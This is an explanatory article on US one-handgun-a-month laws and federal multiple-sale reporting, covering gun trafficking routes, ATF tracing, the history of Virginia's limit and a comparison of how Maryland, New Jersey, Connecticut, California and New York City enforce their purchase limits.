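# One-handgun-a-month laws and multiple handgun sale reporting in the United States

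## How do legally sold handguns reach criminals in other states?

A one-handgun-a-month law prohibits people from buying more than one handgun in any 30-day period. Some states have these laws. Federal law has no such limit, but it requires dealers who sell two or more handguns to the same customer within five consecutive business days to notify the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses dealers and traces guns for the police. Both measures target people who buy handguns in bulk from dealers and resell them illegally, often in another state.

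That trade depends on a few features of American gun law, most of which date from the Gun Control Act of 1968.

### The shop counter and the private sale

Anyone who deals in guns as a business needs a federal licence. A licensed dealer must ask each buyer for identification, have the buyer sign a form, start a criminal-history check and keep a record of the sale, according to the National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition*, a review of research mostly from the 1990s. The check is meant to stop sales to people whom federal law bars from buying, such as convicted felons and minors.

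A private owner who sells a gun has far fewer duties than a licensed dealer. According to ATF, when the buyer and seller are unlicensed residents of the same state, federal law doesn't require them to keep a record or use a dealer. It also doesn't require a background check. The seller breaks federal law only by selling to someone he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is barred from having a gun. Giffords' *Background Check Procedures*, a legal summary from a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, lists 22 states and the District of Columbia as having extended background checks beyond the federal requirement. Eighteen of those states and the District require a check for every sale.

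The National Academies cite an estimate of about 2 million private gun sales a year in the 1990s, or 30 to 40 percent of all gun transactions. Most criminals get their guns on this private market. In a survey of 1,874 imprisoned felons, only 21 percent had obtained their most recent handgun from a shop, while 44 percent had obtained it from family or friends and 26 percent from the street, drug dealers or fences. Theft also supplies this market, but a great many of its guns were first sold lawfully by dealers. A buyer who passes a dealer's background check can resell a pistol the same day without any check on the next buyer.

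### The home-state rule and the straw buyer

The 1968 act also restricts handgun sales across state lines, through three provisions quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *Elite Precision Customs L.L.C. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2026). An unlicensed person may not bring home a gun obtained in another state, or sell a gun to an unlicensed resident of another state. A dealer may not sell a gun to a resident of another state, except for a rifle or shotgun sold face to face in compliance with the law of both states.

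Handguns have no such exception. A New Yorker who wants to buy a pistol from a shop in Georgia must have it sent to a willing dealer in New York and collect it there. One of the plaintiffs in the case, a New Mexico resident, typically pays $30 to $40 for this. The court held the ban unconstitutional in September 2026, but it was in force throughout the decades covered by the research on gun trafficking.

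The rule is a practical obstacle for gun traffickers, who move guns from the legal market into illegal hands, whether within one state or across state lines. A trafficker from New York cannot simply drive south and buy handguns at a gun shop, because his driving licence shows that he lives in another state. He needs false identification, a dealer willing to falsify the sales records, or a local resident to buy the guns for him.

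The local may be a straw buyer, an eligible person who buys a gun for someone who either could not pass the background check or wants to keep his name off the paperwork. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Understanding Minnesota's private-transfer exception suggests the best path to reducing gun violence* (2019) explains that buyers must state on the purchase form whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer" of the gun. A straw buyer has to lie in answer to that question, which breaks federal law. The lie is hard to catch because the background check covers only the person at the counter, and the straw buyer has a clean record and a local address.

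A trafficker can also buy the guns himself in his home state. A Georgia resident who buys pistols there in his own name and drives them north is not a straw buyer, because he is the actual buyer. He breaks the law later, when he sells the pistols across state lines or deals in guns without a licence. To a dealer, his purchase and a straw purchase look much alike, and both appear lawful.

### What makes the trip worthwhile

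In *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, the economist Knight (2011) cites a trafficker who reported buying guns legally in Virginia for $150 to $200 and reselling them in New York for $500 to $600. At those prices, ten guns would yield a profit of $3,000 to $4,500 before travel and any payment to a straw buyer. Knight took this single account from a 2008 report by the coalition Mayors Against Illegal Guns, and he calls such evidence anecdotal.

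Illegal guns can cost less than legal ones. In a survey of juvenile inmates that the National Academies cite, 61 percent of those who got their guns from a retail outlet had paid more than $100, compared with 30 percent of those who got them from informal or street sources. The reviewers could not tell whether lower quality explained the difference. Old and stolen pistols can be cheap anywhere, so the markup in the Virginia example probably applies only to decent handguns taken to places where they are hard to buy.

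Knight builds a small model of the trafficker's choice. Suppose a trafficker sells in one state and can buy in any other. Leaving aside chance and other differences between states, the value to him of buying in a given source state is roughly:

value = α + β × (street price where he sells) − γ × (strictness of the source state's laws) − (cost of travel)

The important term is γ, which measures how strongly a state's strict laws deter traffickers from buying there. If γ is zero, traffickers ignore state law when they choose where to buy, and one state's lax laws do its neighbours no particular harm. If γ is positive, guns should flow from lax states to strict ones, mostly over short distances, and a state that tightens its laws raises the street price of guns in other states and reduces the number that criminals there buy. That last result is the theoretical case that purchase limits help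 other states, provided that a limit does make buying harder for traffickers.

Determining whether γ is positive requires knowing where crime guns come from. Nearly everything researchers know about this comes from ATF traces.

### How ATF traces a gun

A trace reconstructs a recovered gun's path from its maker to its first retail buyer. It works because the 1968 act requires makers and importers to mark every gun with a serial number and other details, and requires every licensee to record each gun that comes in and goes out. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes the steps:

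1. Police recover a gun and send the tracing centre a description of it, including the maker, model, calibre and serial number.
2. Staff check the description against reference tables. About 30 percent of guns arrive misidentified, and staff can correct most of these errors.
3. Staff look for the gun in the data that ATF already holds, such as earlier traces, theft reports and dealers' reports of multiple sales. A match can save most of the remaining work.
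4. If there is no match, the centre follows the gun from the maker or importer to a wholesaler, and from the wholesaler to a shop.
5. The shop has 24 hours to answer. It finds the form that the buyer signed, and the centre passes the buyer's name to the police.

If the shop has closed, ATF staff search its old records, which dealers must send to the agency when they go out of business. ATF received more than 65 million pages of these records in 2021, and it used such records to complete 53 percent of the trace requests it received between 2000 and 2021.

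Gun tracing is laborious by design. The United States has no national register of gun sales, and since 2012 Congress has permanently barred ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records. Even so, ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the tracing centre, updated in November 2026, lists nearly 655,000 requests for fiscal year 2025. Roughly three-quarters of requests produce a lead that police can use, by ATF's own count (2026).

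A trace normally ends at the first retail sale. It will not show whether the first buyer sold the gun privately, lent it, lost it or had it stolen, because federal law does not require a record of those events. (A gun that returns to a dealer's stock is an exception, since the next sale creates a new record.) The name at the end of a trace may therefore belong to a straw buyer, a burglary victim or someone who sold a pistol to a neighbour ten years ago. *Firearms Tracing*, published by the gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, makes this point and stresses that a trace is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

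Every successful trace identifies a gun's source state and its time to crime. The source state is the state where the gun was first sold at retail, which ATF determines from the location of the final dealer. Time to crime is the period between that sale and the gun's recovery by police. Researchers widely treat a time to crime of less than a year as a sign that someone diverted the gun into illegal hands, according to the University of Michigan's summary of a 2026 study.

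Time to crime is most informative when police also know who had the gun. In one analysis reported by the National Academies, 32 percent of the traceable handguns recovered in 38 cities were less than three years old, and police found only 18 percent of these newer guns with their first buyer. The rest had changed hands in some way within three years of being sold.

### The route up Interstate 95

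Interstate 95 runs up the East Coast from Florida through Georgia, the Carolinas and Virginia to New York and beyond. Police, researchers and campaigners have long regarded it as a supply line for guns. The table uses two editions of ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* to show the source states of guns that police recovered in New York in 2023 and in New Jersey in 2024. It counts all types of gun, though about four in five were handguns, and leaves out guns whose source state ATF could not identify.

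| State of first retail sale | Recovered in New York, 2023 | Recovered in New Jersey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The same state | 1,506 (19%) | 658 (21%) |
| Georgia | 954 (12%) | 404 (13%) |
| Virginia | 634 (8%) | 242 (8%) |
| Pennsylvania | 599 (8%) | 522 (16%) |
| South Carolina | 593 (8%) | 230 (7%) |
| North Carolina | 591 (8%) | 267 (8%) |
| Florida | 589 (8%) | 162 (5%) |
| All others | 2,322 (30%) | 701 (22%) |
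| Total | 7,788 | 3,186 |

About four in five guns came from another state. The five southeastern states on the route supplied 43 percent of New York's guns and 41 percent of New Jersey's. Distance alone cannot explain this, since 65 of New Jersey's guns came from Alabama and only 36 from New York, which borders New Jersey and has several times Alabama's population.

The National Academies found that gun owners moving between states could not sufficiently explain how the guns got there. Some researchers have argued for this explanation, noting that 9.4 percent of Americans moved to another state between 1985 and 1990. But migration does not explain why so many more guns come from some states than from others, or why new guns are so common among those that reach cities with strict gun laws. An analysis of out-of-state handguns in those cities concluded that they arrived soon after the retail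 sale, which fits trafficking better than owners moving house.

Of the New York guns for which ATF could calculate a time to crime in 2023, only 11 percent had been sold within the year before police recovered them, and 64 percent had been sold at least three years before. The average was 9.8 years, compared with 6.8 nationally. Quick resale after a bulk purchase is therefore unlikely to account for most of the guns that New York's police recover. The figures do not refute the courier account, however, because they mix local guns with imported ones, and a smuggled pistol can circulate for years before police find it. ATF also warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use.

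Knight used ATF's 2009 data to build a table of gun flows between all 50 states, and scored each state by how many of ten anti-trafficking laws it had. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, especially between states that were close together. He also found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws, though that result relied on extra assumptions and an indirect measure of possession. His main result supports the general idea that traffickers buy guns where laws are weak. It doesn't show whether they avoid purchase limits in particular, because the ten laws included purchase permits and checks at gun shows but no purchase limit.

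Guns also move between states on routes other than Interstate 95. The largest route overall runs from Arizona to California, according to a February 2026 study described in *California's Crime Gun Report Points to Glock and Turner's Outdoorsman*, an article on Smoking Gun, a news site run by the gun-control group Everytown.

### Limit the purchases, or report them

A background check does little to stop a trafficker with a clean record and a local address. The number of guns he buys can set him apart from an ordinary customer. Most people don't need six similar pistols in a week, although a collector or a security firm might want them.

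Lawmakers have responded to bulk buying with purchase limits and reporting rules. Under a purchase limit, the dealer must refuse to sell a customer a second handgun until a set period ends, so a trafficker has to wait, recruit more straw buyers or shop in another state. Under the federal reporting rule, the customer takes the guns home the same day, and the dealer sends details of the sale to ATF and to a local or state police official. *Reporting Multiple Firearms Sales or Other Dispositions* says ATF wants these details because a crime gun from a multiple purchase may indicate trafficking. The report is therefore most useful after police recover one of the guns.

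## How does Virginia's limit work, and why was it passed, repealed and restored?

Virginia has enacted a one-handgun-a-month law twice. The first took effect in July 1993 and lasted until July 2012. The second took effect in July 2020 and remains law. Both make it a crime for a buyer to exceed the limit and let the State Police grant waivers. The current law has more exemptions than the first, and the most important covers everyone with a Virginia concealed handgun permit.

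### The "firearms supermarket"

In the early 1990s Virginia was known as the place where East Coast gun traffickers bought their guns. ATF had traced 41 percent of a sample of guns seized in New York City in 1991 to Virginia dealers, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study of Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996). The study is the fullest official account of the first law and also reprints two traffickers' stories.

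Owen Francis, who lived in the Bronx, drove to Virginia in March 1991 and got a Virginia driving licence without having to prove that he lived there. He used it to evade the federal ban on selling handguns to residents of other states. He bought five cheap pistols and sold them in New York. Police arrested him when he came back a few weeks later for four more. On a larger scale, Edward Daily hired straw buyers to purchase about 150 handguns in Virginia and North Carolina, then traded them in New York for cash and drugs, at a profit of $300 to $600 each.

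A 30-day limit would have slowed both men without making either business impossible. Francis would have needed four months to collect his first five pistols. A straw buyer who bought a handgun every 30 days could get 13 in a year, so Daily would have needed a dozen such buyers for a full year to reach 150.

Governor Douglas Wilder, a Democrat, made the limit a priority for the 1993 legislative session. In his *State of the Commonwealth Address* (1993), he told legislators that Virginia had become "the firearms supermarket of choice" for the Atlantic seaboard, and complained that even a Batman comic had taken up the subject. He said that he owned a gun and didn't want to stop law-abiding people from owning them, but that nobody was entitled to buy as many handguns as he could afford. He also asked legislators to make dealers tell the State Police how many guns each customer was buying, and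 to let the police keep records of approved sales for 12 months.

A survey of 815 randomly chosen adult Virginians found majority support for the limit, and support was at least 50 percent in every group examined. Opponents were more likely to be young, male, white and rural, and to own handguns. Even so, hunters and gun owners supported the limit at a higher rate than they usually supported gun control, because most people thought it wouldn't inconvenience legitimate owners.

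### A fight over the exceptions

By February 1993 it was fairly clear that some limit would pass, and legislators argued mostly about who could exceed it. Wilder's original bill gave the State Police considerable discretion over requests to buy more than one handgun. He then agreed to a compromise with a group of mostly Republican legislators, under which buyers would get a certificate if they proved their identity and Virginia residence and gave a lawful purpose.

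The House of Delegates rejected the compromise 65 to 34 on February 8 and passed the stricter original version 59 to 41, according to Edds (1993), who covered the session for the Roanoke Times. Clinton Miller, a rural Republican who supported the stricter version, asked how many handguns a law-abiding person needed each month to be happy. Opponents disputed that Virginia was a gunrunning state, and the House majority leader, Richard Cranwell, thought the limit distracted from the cities' problems.

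The Senate passed the compromise 35 to 4 the next day. Richard Saslaw, a Democrat, voted for it but called it a "sham" that would let people buy as many guns as they liked, the Roanoke Times (1993) reported. House Speaker Thomas Moss objected most to the exception for "lawful business and personal use". Edds (1993) reported in *Gun Bill Nears Approval* that Moss thought the exception was big enough to drive a tractor truck through.

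Moss eventually gave in because he feared that otherwise no bill would pass. On February 24 the House voted 57 to 39 to accept the compromise, but added an amendment from Andy Guest, a Republican, that exempted all sales between private individuals. Gun-control lobbyists were furious. Even Cranwell, who opposed any limit, predicted that the amendment would create a cottage industry of people dodging the law.

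Wilder wanted the amendment removed, and the next day the House passed a version without it by 60 to 40 (Edds, 1993, *Assembly Adopts Gun Limit Bill*). Chuck Cunningham of the National Rifle Association (NRA) complained that legislators had made it a crime to transfer two handguns to your brother at the same time, and predicted that nobody would be able to enforce the rule. Supporters of the compromise predicted that few criminals would dare ask the police for a certificate.

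Wilder signed two bills sponsored by James Almand. House Bill 1592 created the purchase limit, which took effect on July 1, 1993. House Bill 1602 required dealers to give the State Police more detail about multiple purchases and let the police keep those records for 12 months instead of 30 days.

Cunningham had a point about enforcement. Wilder had removed the private-sale exemption from the bill, so the law as written covered every purchase by anyone who was not a licensed dealer, including purchases from private sellers. In practice, private sales remained exempt. Dealers had to contact the State Police before each sale but private sellers did not, so the police could not count private purchases. When the State Police reported on the law two years later, they described it as applying only to sales by licensed dealers.

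### What the waiver records show

Miller had argued strongly for the law, but in the 1995 session, less than two years after it took effect, he introduced House Bill 2427 to repeal it. He said the limit had not reduced trafficking as intended. Before voting on the bill, a House committee asked the Crime Commission, an advisory body of legislators and appointees, to study the question.

The State Police gave the Crime Commission a count of every application to exceed the limit between July 1993 and June 1995:

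| Stated purpose | Applications | Certificates issued | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector series | 498 (60%) | 464 | 34 |
| Lawful personal use | 294 (35%) | 268 | 26 |
| Lawful business use | 30 (4%) | 26 | 4 |
| Bulk purchase, such as from an estate | 8 (1%) | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 830 | 763 | 67 |

Only one of the 67 denials was for a felony conviction. The police turned down 34 applications because the applicant gave an unacceptable reason. They also counted as denials 26 withdrawn applications and six from people who had not needed to apply.

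These figures are evidence against two of the predictions from 1993. Moss's tractor-truck exception, for lawful personal use, drew about a dozen applications a month statewide, so traffickers cannot have used it in any volume. Wayne LaPierre of the NRA had warned that black applicants would wait years for a certificate. The police published no breakdown by race, but they processed all 830 applications within the two years and approved 92 percent.

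It is harder to tell whether the limit stopped many people from buying in bulk. The State Police found that only 6 percent of Virginia handgun sales in 1990–91, before the law, were multiple purchases, so the limit did not affect the great majority of sales. The police handled 436,547 gun transactions of all kinds in the law's first two years. If only a quarter of those were handgun sales and the 6 percent rate had continued, there would have been about 6,500 multiple purchases, nearly eight times the number of applications. By this rough estimate, most people who would have bought two or more handguns spread their purchases out, gave up, bought privately or broke the law.

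The State Police nevertheless told the Commission that the law did not appear to have significantly affected the number of multiple purchases. They gave no count of such purchases, and their claim is hard to reconcile with so few certificates. Paul Blackman, the NRA's researcher, used the same point to argue that Virginia had only made life harder for collectors.

### The Crime Commission's verdict

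A subcommittee of the Commission heard the evidence on August 29, 1995. This included the State Police figures and a study by Douglas Weil and Rebecca Knox of the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a gun-control group. The study found that guns bought after the limit took effect were less likely to be traced back to Virginia. Blackman, speaking for the state's gun dealers, replied that trace data were worthless for this purpose. The subcommittee voted 6–2 to recommend keeping the law unchanged, and the full Commission adopted the recommendation in November.

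Some of the members had already taken sides on the limit. Almand, who had sponsored it, seconded the motion to keep it, and Guest, who had tried to exempt private sales, cast one of the two votes against the motion.

The Commission based its recommendation partly on its finding that the limit had made Virginia less important as a source of trafficked guns. It cited ATF data that ranked Virginia eighth among source states, down from first. The State Police's report ranked Virginia third among source states for guns recovered in New York, though the police warned that this ranking was misleading. The police also thought the law might take years to have its full effect because so many guns were already in private hands.

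The Commission also found that the law did not unduly burden law-abiding buyers, since the police had denied only 8 percent of applications. This is weak evidence, because a low denial rate shows only that the process was easy for people who applied. It leaves out people who wanted a second handgun but decided that a sworn application was too much trouble.

Members of the Republican administration that followed Wilder's were lukewarm about the law. Jerry Kilgore, the secretary of public safety, said that it might have reduced the number of guns going to the Northeast but had not cut Virginia's own crime rate, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995). Wilder had argued for the limit mainly as a way to reduce the number of guns leaving the state, so Kilgore was conceding that it might have done what Wilder wanted. The law was still politically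 weak because Virginians bore the inconvenience while most of any benefit went to people elsewhere.

### Repeal in 2012

The law stayed in force for another 17 years, but legislators exempted more people from it. The original law did not exempt people with concealed handgun permits, but by 2012 it did. Shooting Illustrated's *Sales Soar After Repeal of Virginia's One-Gun-A-Month Law* (2012) described the limit as applying only to Virginians without such a permit.

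This made the limit easier to attack. Senator Bill Carrico, the sponsor of the Senate's repeal bill, called the law "unnecessary and outdated", according to The Commonwealth Times' *Senate votes to repeal gun purchase limit* (2012). He argued that repeal would bring Virginia into line with most other states, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Only 1 handgun a month* (2012). Chris Cox, the NRA's chief lobbyist, said that "rationing" guns only burdened lawful buyers, in NRA-ILA's *Virginia General Assembly Passes Legislation to Repeal One Gun a Month* (2012). The NRA told its members in NRA-ILA's *Virginia* (2012) that it had drafted the House bill.

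Defenders of the law argued that Virginia had a duty to other states. "Virginians must look out for our neighbors," said David Marsden, a Democratic senator quoted by The Washington Times (2012). He added that guns bought in Virginia had once been used in most of New York's homicides. That claim went well beyond the evidence, since ATF's 41 percent figure referred to a sample of seized guns, not murder weapons.

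The House voted 66 to 32 to repeal the limit, and the Senate voted 21 to 19. Governor Bob McDonnell, a Republican, had backed the limit as a delegate in 1993, but he signed the repeal, which took effect on July 1, 2012.

### Return in 2020

Democrats won control of the legislature in the 2019 elections and passed a series of gun laws the following spring. Governor Ralph Northam signed the new purchase limit in April 2020, along with a "red flag" law and wider background checks, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Gun Rights Groups Sue Over Renewed Virginia Handgun Limit Law* (2020).

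The arguments had changed little since 1993. Jonathan Lowy, a lawyer for the gun-control group Brady, said that traffickers often bought several guns at once and that limits worked. Erich Pratt of Gun Owners of America called the old law a failure and pointed out that Virginia had been one of the safest states in the eight years without it. Pratt's comparison, like Kilgore's, doesn't measure the law's main purpose. If the limit mostly keeps guns out of New York and Washington, Virginia's own crime rate is a poor test of it.

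Gun Owners of America and others sued before the law took effect. Their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Application for Temporary and Permanent Injunctive Relief* (2020) asked a court in rural Goochland County to declare that the limit violated Virginia's constitution. The plaintiffs' lawyer, David Browne, compared the law to limiting people to one Bible a month. Toby Heytens, the state's solicitor general, answered that people could still buy more handguns with a waiver, so the law worked more like an extra background check.

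Judge Timothy Sanner refused to block the law in June 2020, citing the government's "substantial interest in limiting gun trafficking" and Virginia's history as a source of crime guns, Courthouse News (2020) reported. He was deciding only whether to suspend the law while the case continued, an order that is hard for plaintiffs to win. He ruled two years before the Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws.

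### What happens at the counter

The limit is now subsection R of section 18.2-308.2:2 in the Code of Virginia, *Criminal history record information check required for the transfer of certain firearms*. As that title suggests, it depends on the background check that Virginia already requires for every sale by a dealer. A sale goes as follows:

1. The buyer shows identification and signs a consent form giving his name, date of birth and other details, along with the number of guns he wants in each category. If his driving licence is less than 30 days old, he must also produce a record showing that the state first issued it earlier. Legislators added this rule in 1994, and it would have delayed Owen Francis.
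2. The dealer sends the buyer's details and the number of guns to the State Police by telephone or another approved method.
3. The State Police check whether state or federal law bars the buyer from having a gun. They also check whether he has bought a handgun in the previous 30 days.
4. The police approve or refuse the sale. If they tell the dealer that they cannot answer by the end of his fifth business day, he may go ahead without breaking the law.
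5. The police must delete most records of an approved buyer after 30 days. They may keep records of multiple handgun transactions for 12 months, and a basic log of all requests, with the buyer's name, the dealer, the approval number and the date, for the same period.

The limit applies only to handguns, so a buyer can purchase any number of rifles and shotguns on the same day. Exchanging or replacing a handgun, such as a faulty pistol, does not count as a second purchase if the same dealer sold it to the customer within the previous 30 days.

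The 30 days run from each purchase. Suppose a woman with no exemption buys a pistol on June 1, which counts as day 1. If she tries to buy another at a different shop on June 20, the State Police find the earlier purchase and the dealer has to refuse her. She can buy the second pistol on July 1, day 31, and that purchase starts a new count. The law also bars her from buying one pistol on June 30 and another on July 1, which a calendar-month rule would allow.

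A buyer who exceeds the limit commits a Class 1 misdemeanour, the most serious kind in Virginia, punishable by up to a year in jail. The same section punishes trafficking much more severely. Someone who buys a gun intending to pass it to a person he knows cannot lawfully buy one faces at least a year in prison, or at least five years if he does it with more than one gun. Prosecutors must prove what he knew and intended to convict him of trafficking, but a dealer can refuse a sale over the limit without any proof of motive.

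In July 2020, the restored limit's first month, the State Police refused more than 1,100 people because of it, out of about 1,800 refusals for all reasons, according to the gun-trading site GunsAmerica. More people were refused under the limit that month than had applied for waivers in the first two years of the old law. Some probably didn't expect to be refused, because the police also counted handguns bought in June, before the law took effect.

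A buyer who doesn't want to wait can apply for a waiver. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Application for multiple handgun purchase* (2020), the buyer must swear to the application and submit it in person at a State Police office. A buyer who intends to transfer a gun to someone else must also provide that person's details, including every address from the past five years. The police run an enhanced background check and must issue a certificate if the application meets the requirements. The certificate is valid for seven days, and the dealer keeps it on file for at least two years.

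### Who is exempt

The core of the present law repeats the 1993 law almost word for word. The offence, the 30-day period, the grounds for a waiver and the penalty are the same. Most of the differences between the current Code and the text that the Crime Commission reprinted are in the exemptions.

| Exemption | Original law (as of 1994) | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Police agencies, jails and prisons | Yes | Yes |
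| Licensed private security companies | Yes | Yes |
| Individual police officers | Yes, under a general exemption | Yes |
| Replacement of a lost or stolen handgun, with a police report | Yes | Yes |
| Antique guns | Yes | Yes, with a wider definition |
| Trade-in of one handgun for another, once a day | No | Yes |
| Holders of a Virginia concealed-handgun permit | No | Yes |
| Certain private sales | No | Yes |

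The exemptions in the original law probably cover few of the sales that matter for trafficking. Police agencies and security firms may buy many pistols, but a trafficker would find it hard to buy through them. (South Carolina was stricter with security firms and let each buy only as many pistols as it had guards.) A buyer who says his handgun was stolen must show the dealer a police report that describes the gun and gives the date of the loss, so repeating a false claim would be risky. The antiques exemption now also covers "curios or relics", which include some guns at least 50 years old whose ammunition is no longer made. Few of these collectors' pieces would appeal to someone buying a gun on the street.

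The trade-in exemption lets a person buy a handgun every day if he trades one in each time. He could use it to swap old pistols for better ones to sell, but not to build up a stock.

John Pierce, a Virginia firearms lawyer, writes in his guide *Purchasing multiple handguns in Virginia* that "most gun owners" fall within the exemption for permit holders. He gives no figures, and a lawyer who advises gun owners may meet more permit holders than a gun shop does. The 1,100 refusals in July 2020 show that many buyers still had no permit. But the most frequent handgun buyers have the most reason to get a permit, so permit holders probably make up a larger share of multiple purchases than of the population.

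The argument for this exemption is that permit holders have already satisfied the authorities that they may carry a gun. But the limit is meant to stop buyers who can pass a background check, and a straw buyer with a clean record may well qualify for a permit too. Virginians have not had to show a special need for a permit since 1995. A single permit holder could lawfully buy a dozen pistols at once. Without the exemption, a trafficker would need a dozen buyers or a year to get that many. The permit holder would first have to put his name on a state record, and the dealer would still have to report the sale to ATF, which might deter many people.

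Private sales are the other large gap, although the law exempts only some of them. The exemption covers a purchase from someone who occasionally trades guns to improve a personal collection of curios or relics, or who is selling off such a collection. Read literally, it does not cover a man who buys two ordinary modern pistols from a co-worker in the same week, so he commits a misdemeanour. As in 1993, such purchases are hard to detect. If Virginia resembled the country as a whole, private sales made up a large part of its gun trade, and nobody was counting them. An ATF spokesman told The Virginian-Pilot in 1995 that the limit had already driven some traffickers from dealers to private sellers.

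Virginia has since begun requiring background checks on private sales, which could let the police see some of these purchases. A court blocked the checks in 2025, but another ruling allowed them to resume on July 1, 2026, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jay Jones Secures Victory in Lynchburg Circuit Court*. The checks do not remove the exemption for collectors' sales.

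### The limit in 2026

Three acts passed in 2026 for other purposes amended the section of the Code that contains the limit, but the limit and its exemptions for permit holders and private sales were still in place in July. The Virginia General Assembly's *SB 749* (2026) bans the sale of many semi-automatic "assault firearms" and large magazines, and the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1015* (2026) bars people convicted of misdemeanour hate crimes from having guns.

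Most of the litigation has been over the new assault weapons ban. State and federal judges have put several challenges to the ban on hold, including *Crump v. Katz*, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Stay Order Issued in Virginia's Assault Weapons Ban Case*. The plaintiffs in those cases are challenging restrictions on rifles and magazines and have not contested the handgun limit. The 2020 suit in Goochland did challenge the handgun limit directly. Philip Van Cleave, whose Virginia Citizens Defense League was one of the plaintiffs, promised to continue after an initial loss.

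## How do limits in other places differ?

As of December 2026, four states besides Virginia limit how many guns a person may buy in 30 days: Maryland, New Jersey, Connecticut and California. New York City and the California cities of Los Angeles and Inglewood have their own limits. South Carolina and the District of Columbia used to have limits. The most important practical difference between these laws is whether a shop can find out what a customer recently bought at another shop.

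The table covers the four states and New York City. The entries for Connecticut and New York City come mainly from Giffords' comparison of state laws.

| Place, statute and year passed | Guns counted | Limit | Who keeps the count | Sales covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, Public Safety §§ 5-128 and 5-129 (1996) | Handguns and assault weapons together | One in 30 days | State Police | Dealer and private sales |
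| New Jersey, §§ 2C:58-2(a)(7) and 2C:58-3(i) (2009) | Handguns | One in 30 days, and one per permit | Police issue a permit for each handgun; dealers must not knowingly exceed the limit | Dealer and private sales |
| Connecticut, § 29-33(f) (2023) | Handguns | Three in 30 days | A state agency | Retail sales |
| California, Penal Code §§ 27535 and 27540 (1999, present limit 2025) | All firearms together | Three in 30 days | State Department of Justice | Dealer sales and most private sales |
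| New York City, Administrative Code § 10-302.1 | Handguns, and separately rifles and shotguns | One of each in 90 days | The authority that licensed the buyer | All purchases |

A federal appeals court struck down California's limit of one gun a month in June 2025, and the three-gun limit replaced it in April 2026. Some summaries are out of date, including the one from Giffords, which still gives the one-gun limit.

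### How many guns one buyer can collect

Connecticut and California limit buyers to three handguns in 30 days, which lets a straw buyer collect 39 in a year, compared with 13 under a limit of one in 30 days. In New York City, a straw buyer can get five handguns a year, plus five rifles or shotguns.

Edward Daily would have needed only four straw buyers to collect his 150 handguns in a year under a limit of three a month, compared with a dozen under Virginia's limit and 30 under New York City's. Recruiting four people with clean records is not very hard, so the three-gun limits probably do little against an organised ring. They do more against a lone trafficker who wants ten pistols for one trip.

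A limit of three also lets a customer buy enough handguns at one shop to trigger a federal multiple-sale report. Under a one-gun limit, that should happen only when an exemption applies.

The laws also differ in which guns they count. Connecticut puts no limit on rifles and shotguns. Maryland counts both handguns and assault weapons, but it bans most assault weapons, so in practice its limit applies mostly to handguns. California has the broadest rule, under which a buyer who takes two shotguns and a pistol has reached the limit of three guns in 30 days. Section 27535, as reprinted by FindLaw, also bars buyers from combining guns with completed frames, receivers or unfinished parts in the same 30 days, which prevents someone from buying three guns plus the parts to make several more.

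A limit that counts only handguns leaves out fairly little of the gun trade along Interstate 95, since most of the guns traced along that route are handguns.

### One buyer, two shops

If a man with a clean record buys a pistol at one shop on Monday and tries to buy another across town on Thursday, what happens on Thursday depends on who knows about the first sale.

In Maryland, a dealer must send each buyer's application to the State Police and wait seven days before handing over the gun, according to Giffords Law Center's *Trafficking Straw Purchasing in Maryland*. The police would therefore have both of the man's applications by Thursday, before he had collected either pistol. Section 5-128 of Maryland's Public Safety Article bars him from buying the second. If he buys it anyway, he faces up to three years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both, compared with a maximum of one year in jail in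 Virginia.

California also keeps a central record, but there the man could lawfully buy both pistols and then a third gun. If he instead tries to buy two from each shop, the state Department of Justice can see, when the second shop submits his application, that it would bring his total to four. Under the California Legislature's *AB-1078 Firearms* (2025), the dealer may not deliver the guns once the department has notified the dealer that the buyer is over the limit. Because the dealer's duty depends on that notice, an error in the state's record could let the sale through.

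In Connecticut, a dealer must get an authorisation number from the state for each handgun sale. The state will not issue a fourth number for the same buyer within 30 days, or a seventh if the buyer is a certified firearms instructor.

In New York City, the seller must check with the authority that licensed the buyer before any sale to make sure that the buyer has not bought another gun in the previous 90 days. If the authority has a record of the sale, a man who bought a gun on Monday could not buy a second on Thursday or for about 12 weeks after that.

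In New Jersey, a buyer needs a separate police permit for each handgun and must give it to the seller, whether a dealer or a private owner. An undated NRA-ILA guide describes the permit as a form in four copies, on which the seller fills in the details of the sale. A buyer with only one permit hands it over at the first shop and has none left for a purchase at a second.

New Jersey allows one handgun per permit, but a buyer with two permits could still try to buy two handguns in the same week. The state evidently expected this, because the statute, quoted in NRA-ILA's *NRA Files Legal Challenge to New Jersey’s “One-Gun-A-Month” Law* (2025), also allows "no more than one handgun" in any 30-day period. If he buys one pistol on Monday and another from a different dealer on Thursday, the second purchase breaks the 30-day rule, but his permit does not show the second dealer that he made the first.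 Each seller keeps a copy of the permit, so investigators could match the two sales later, perhaps after police recover one of the pistols.

New Jersey dealers also may not "knowingly deliver" more than one handgun to the same person within 30 days. By itself, this rule would catch a buyer only if he went back to the first dealer or told the second about his earlier purchase. A dealer who does not know about that purchase does not break the law, so the rule is useful mainly against a crooked dealer who repeatedly sells to the same trafficker.

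A central record is therefore the best of the three designs at spacing out purchases, since it can stop the second sale before the gun leaves the shop. Permits, however, let police ask why someone wants several handguns before he buys any of them. A New Jersey buyer who wants ten handguns, for example, must ask the police for ten permits. A permit also gives an honest private seller a simple way to check a stranger.

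None of the three designs does much to stop someone from getting a second handgun through another buyer. If a man buys one pistol and sends his girlfriend to another shop for a second, the state records one purchase for each of them. A convincing false identity would also make his purchases look like those of two people.

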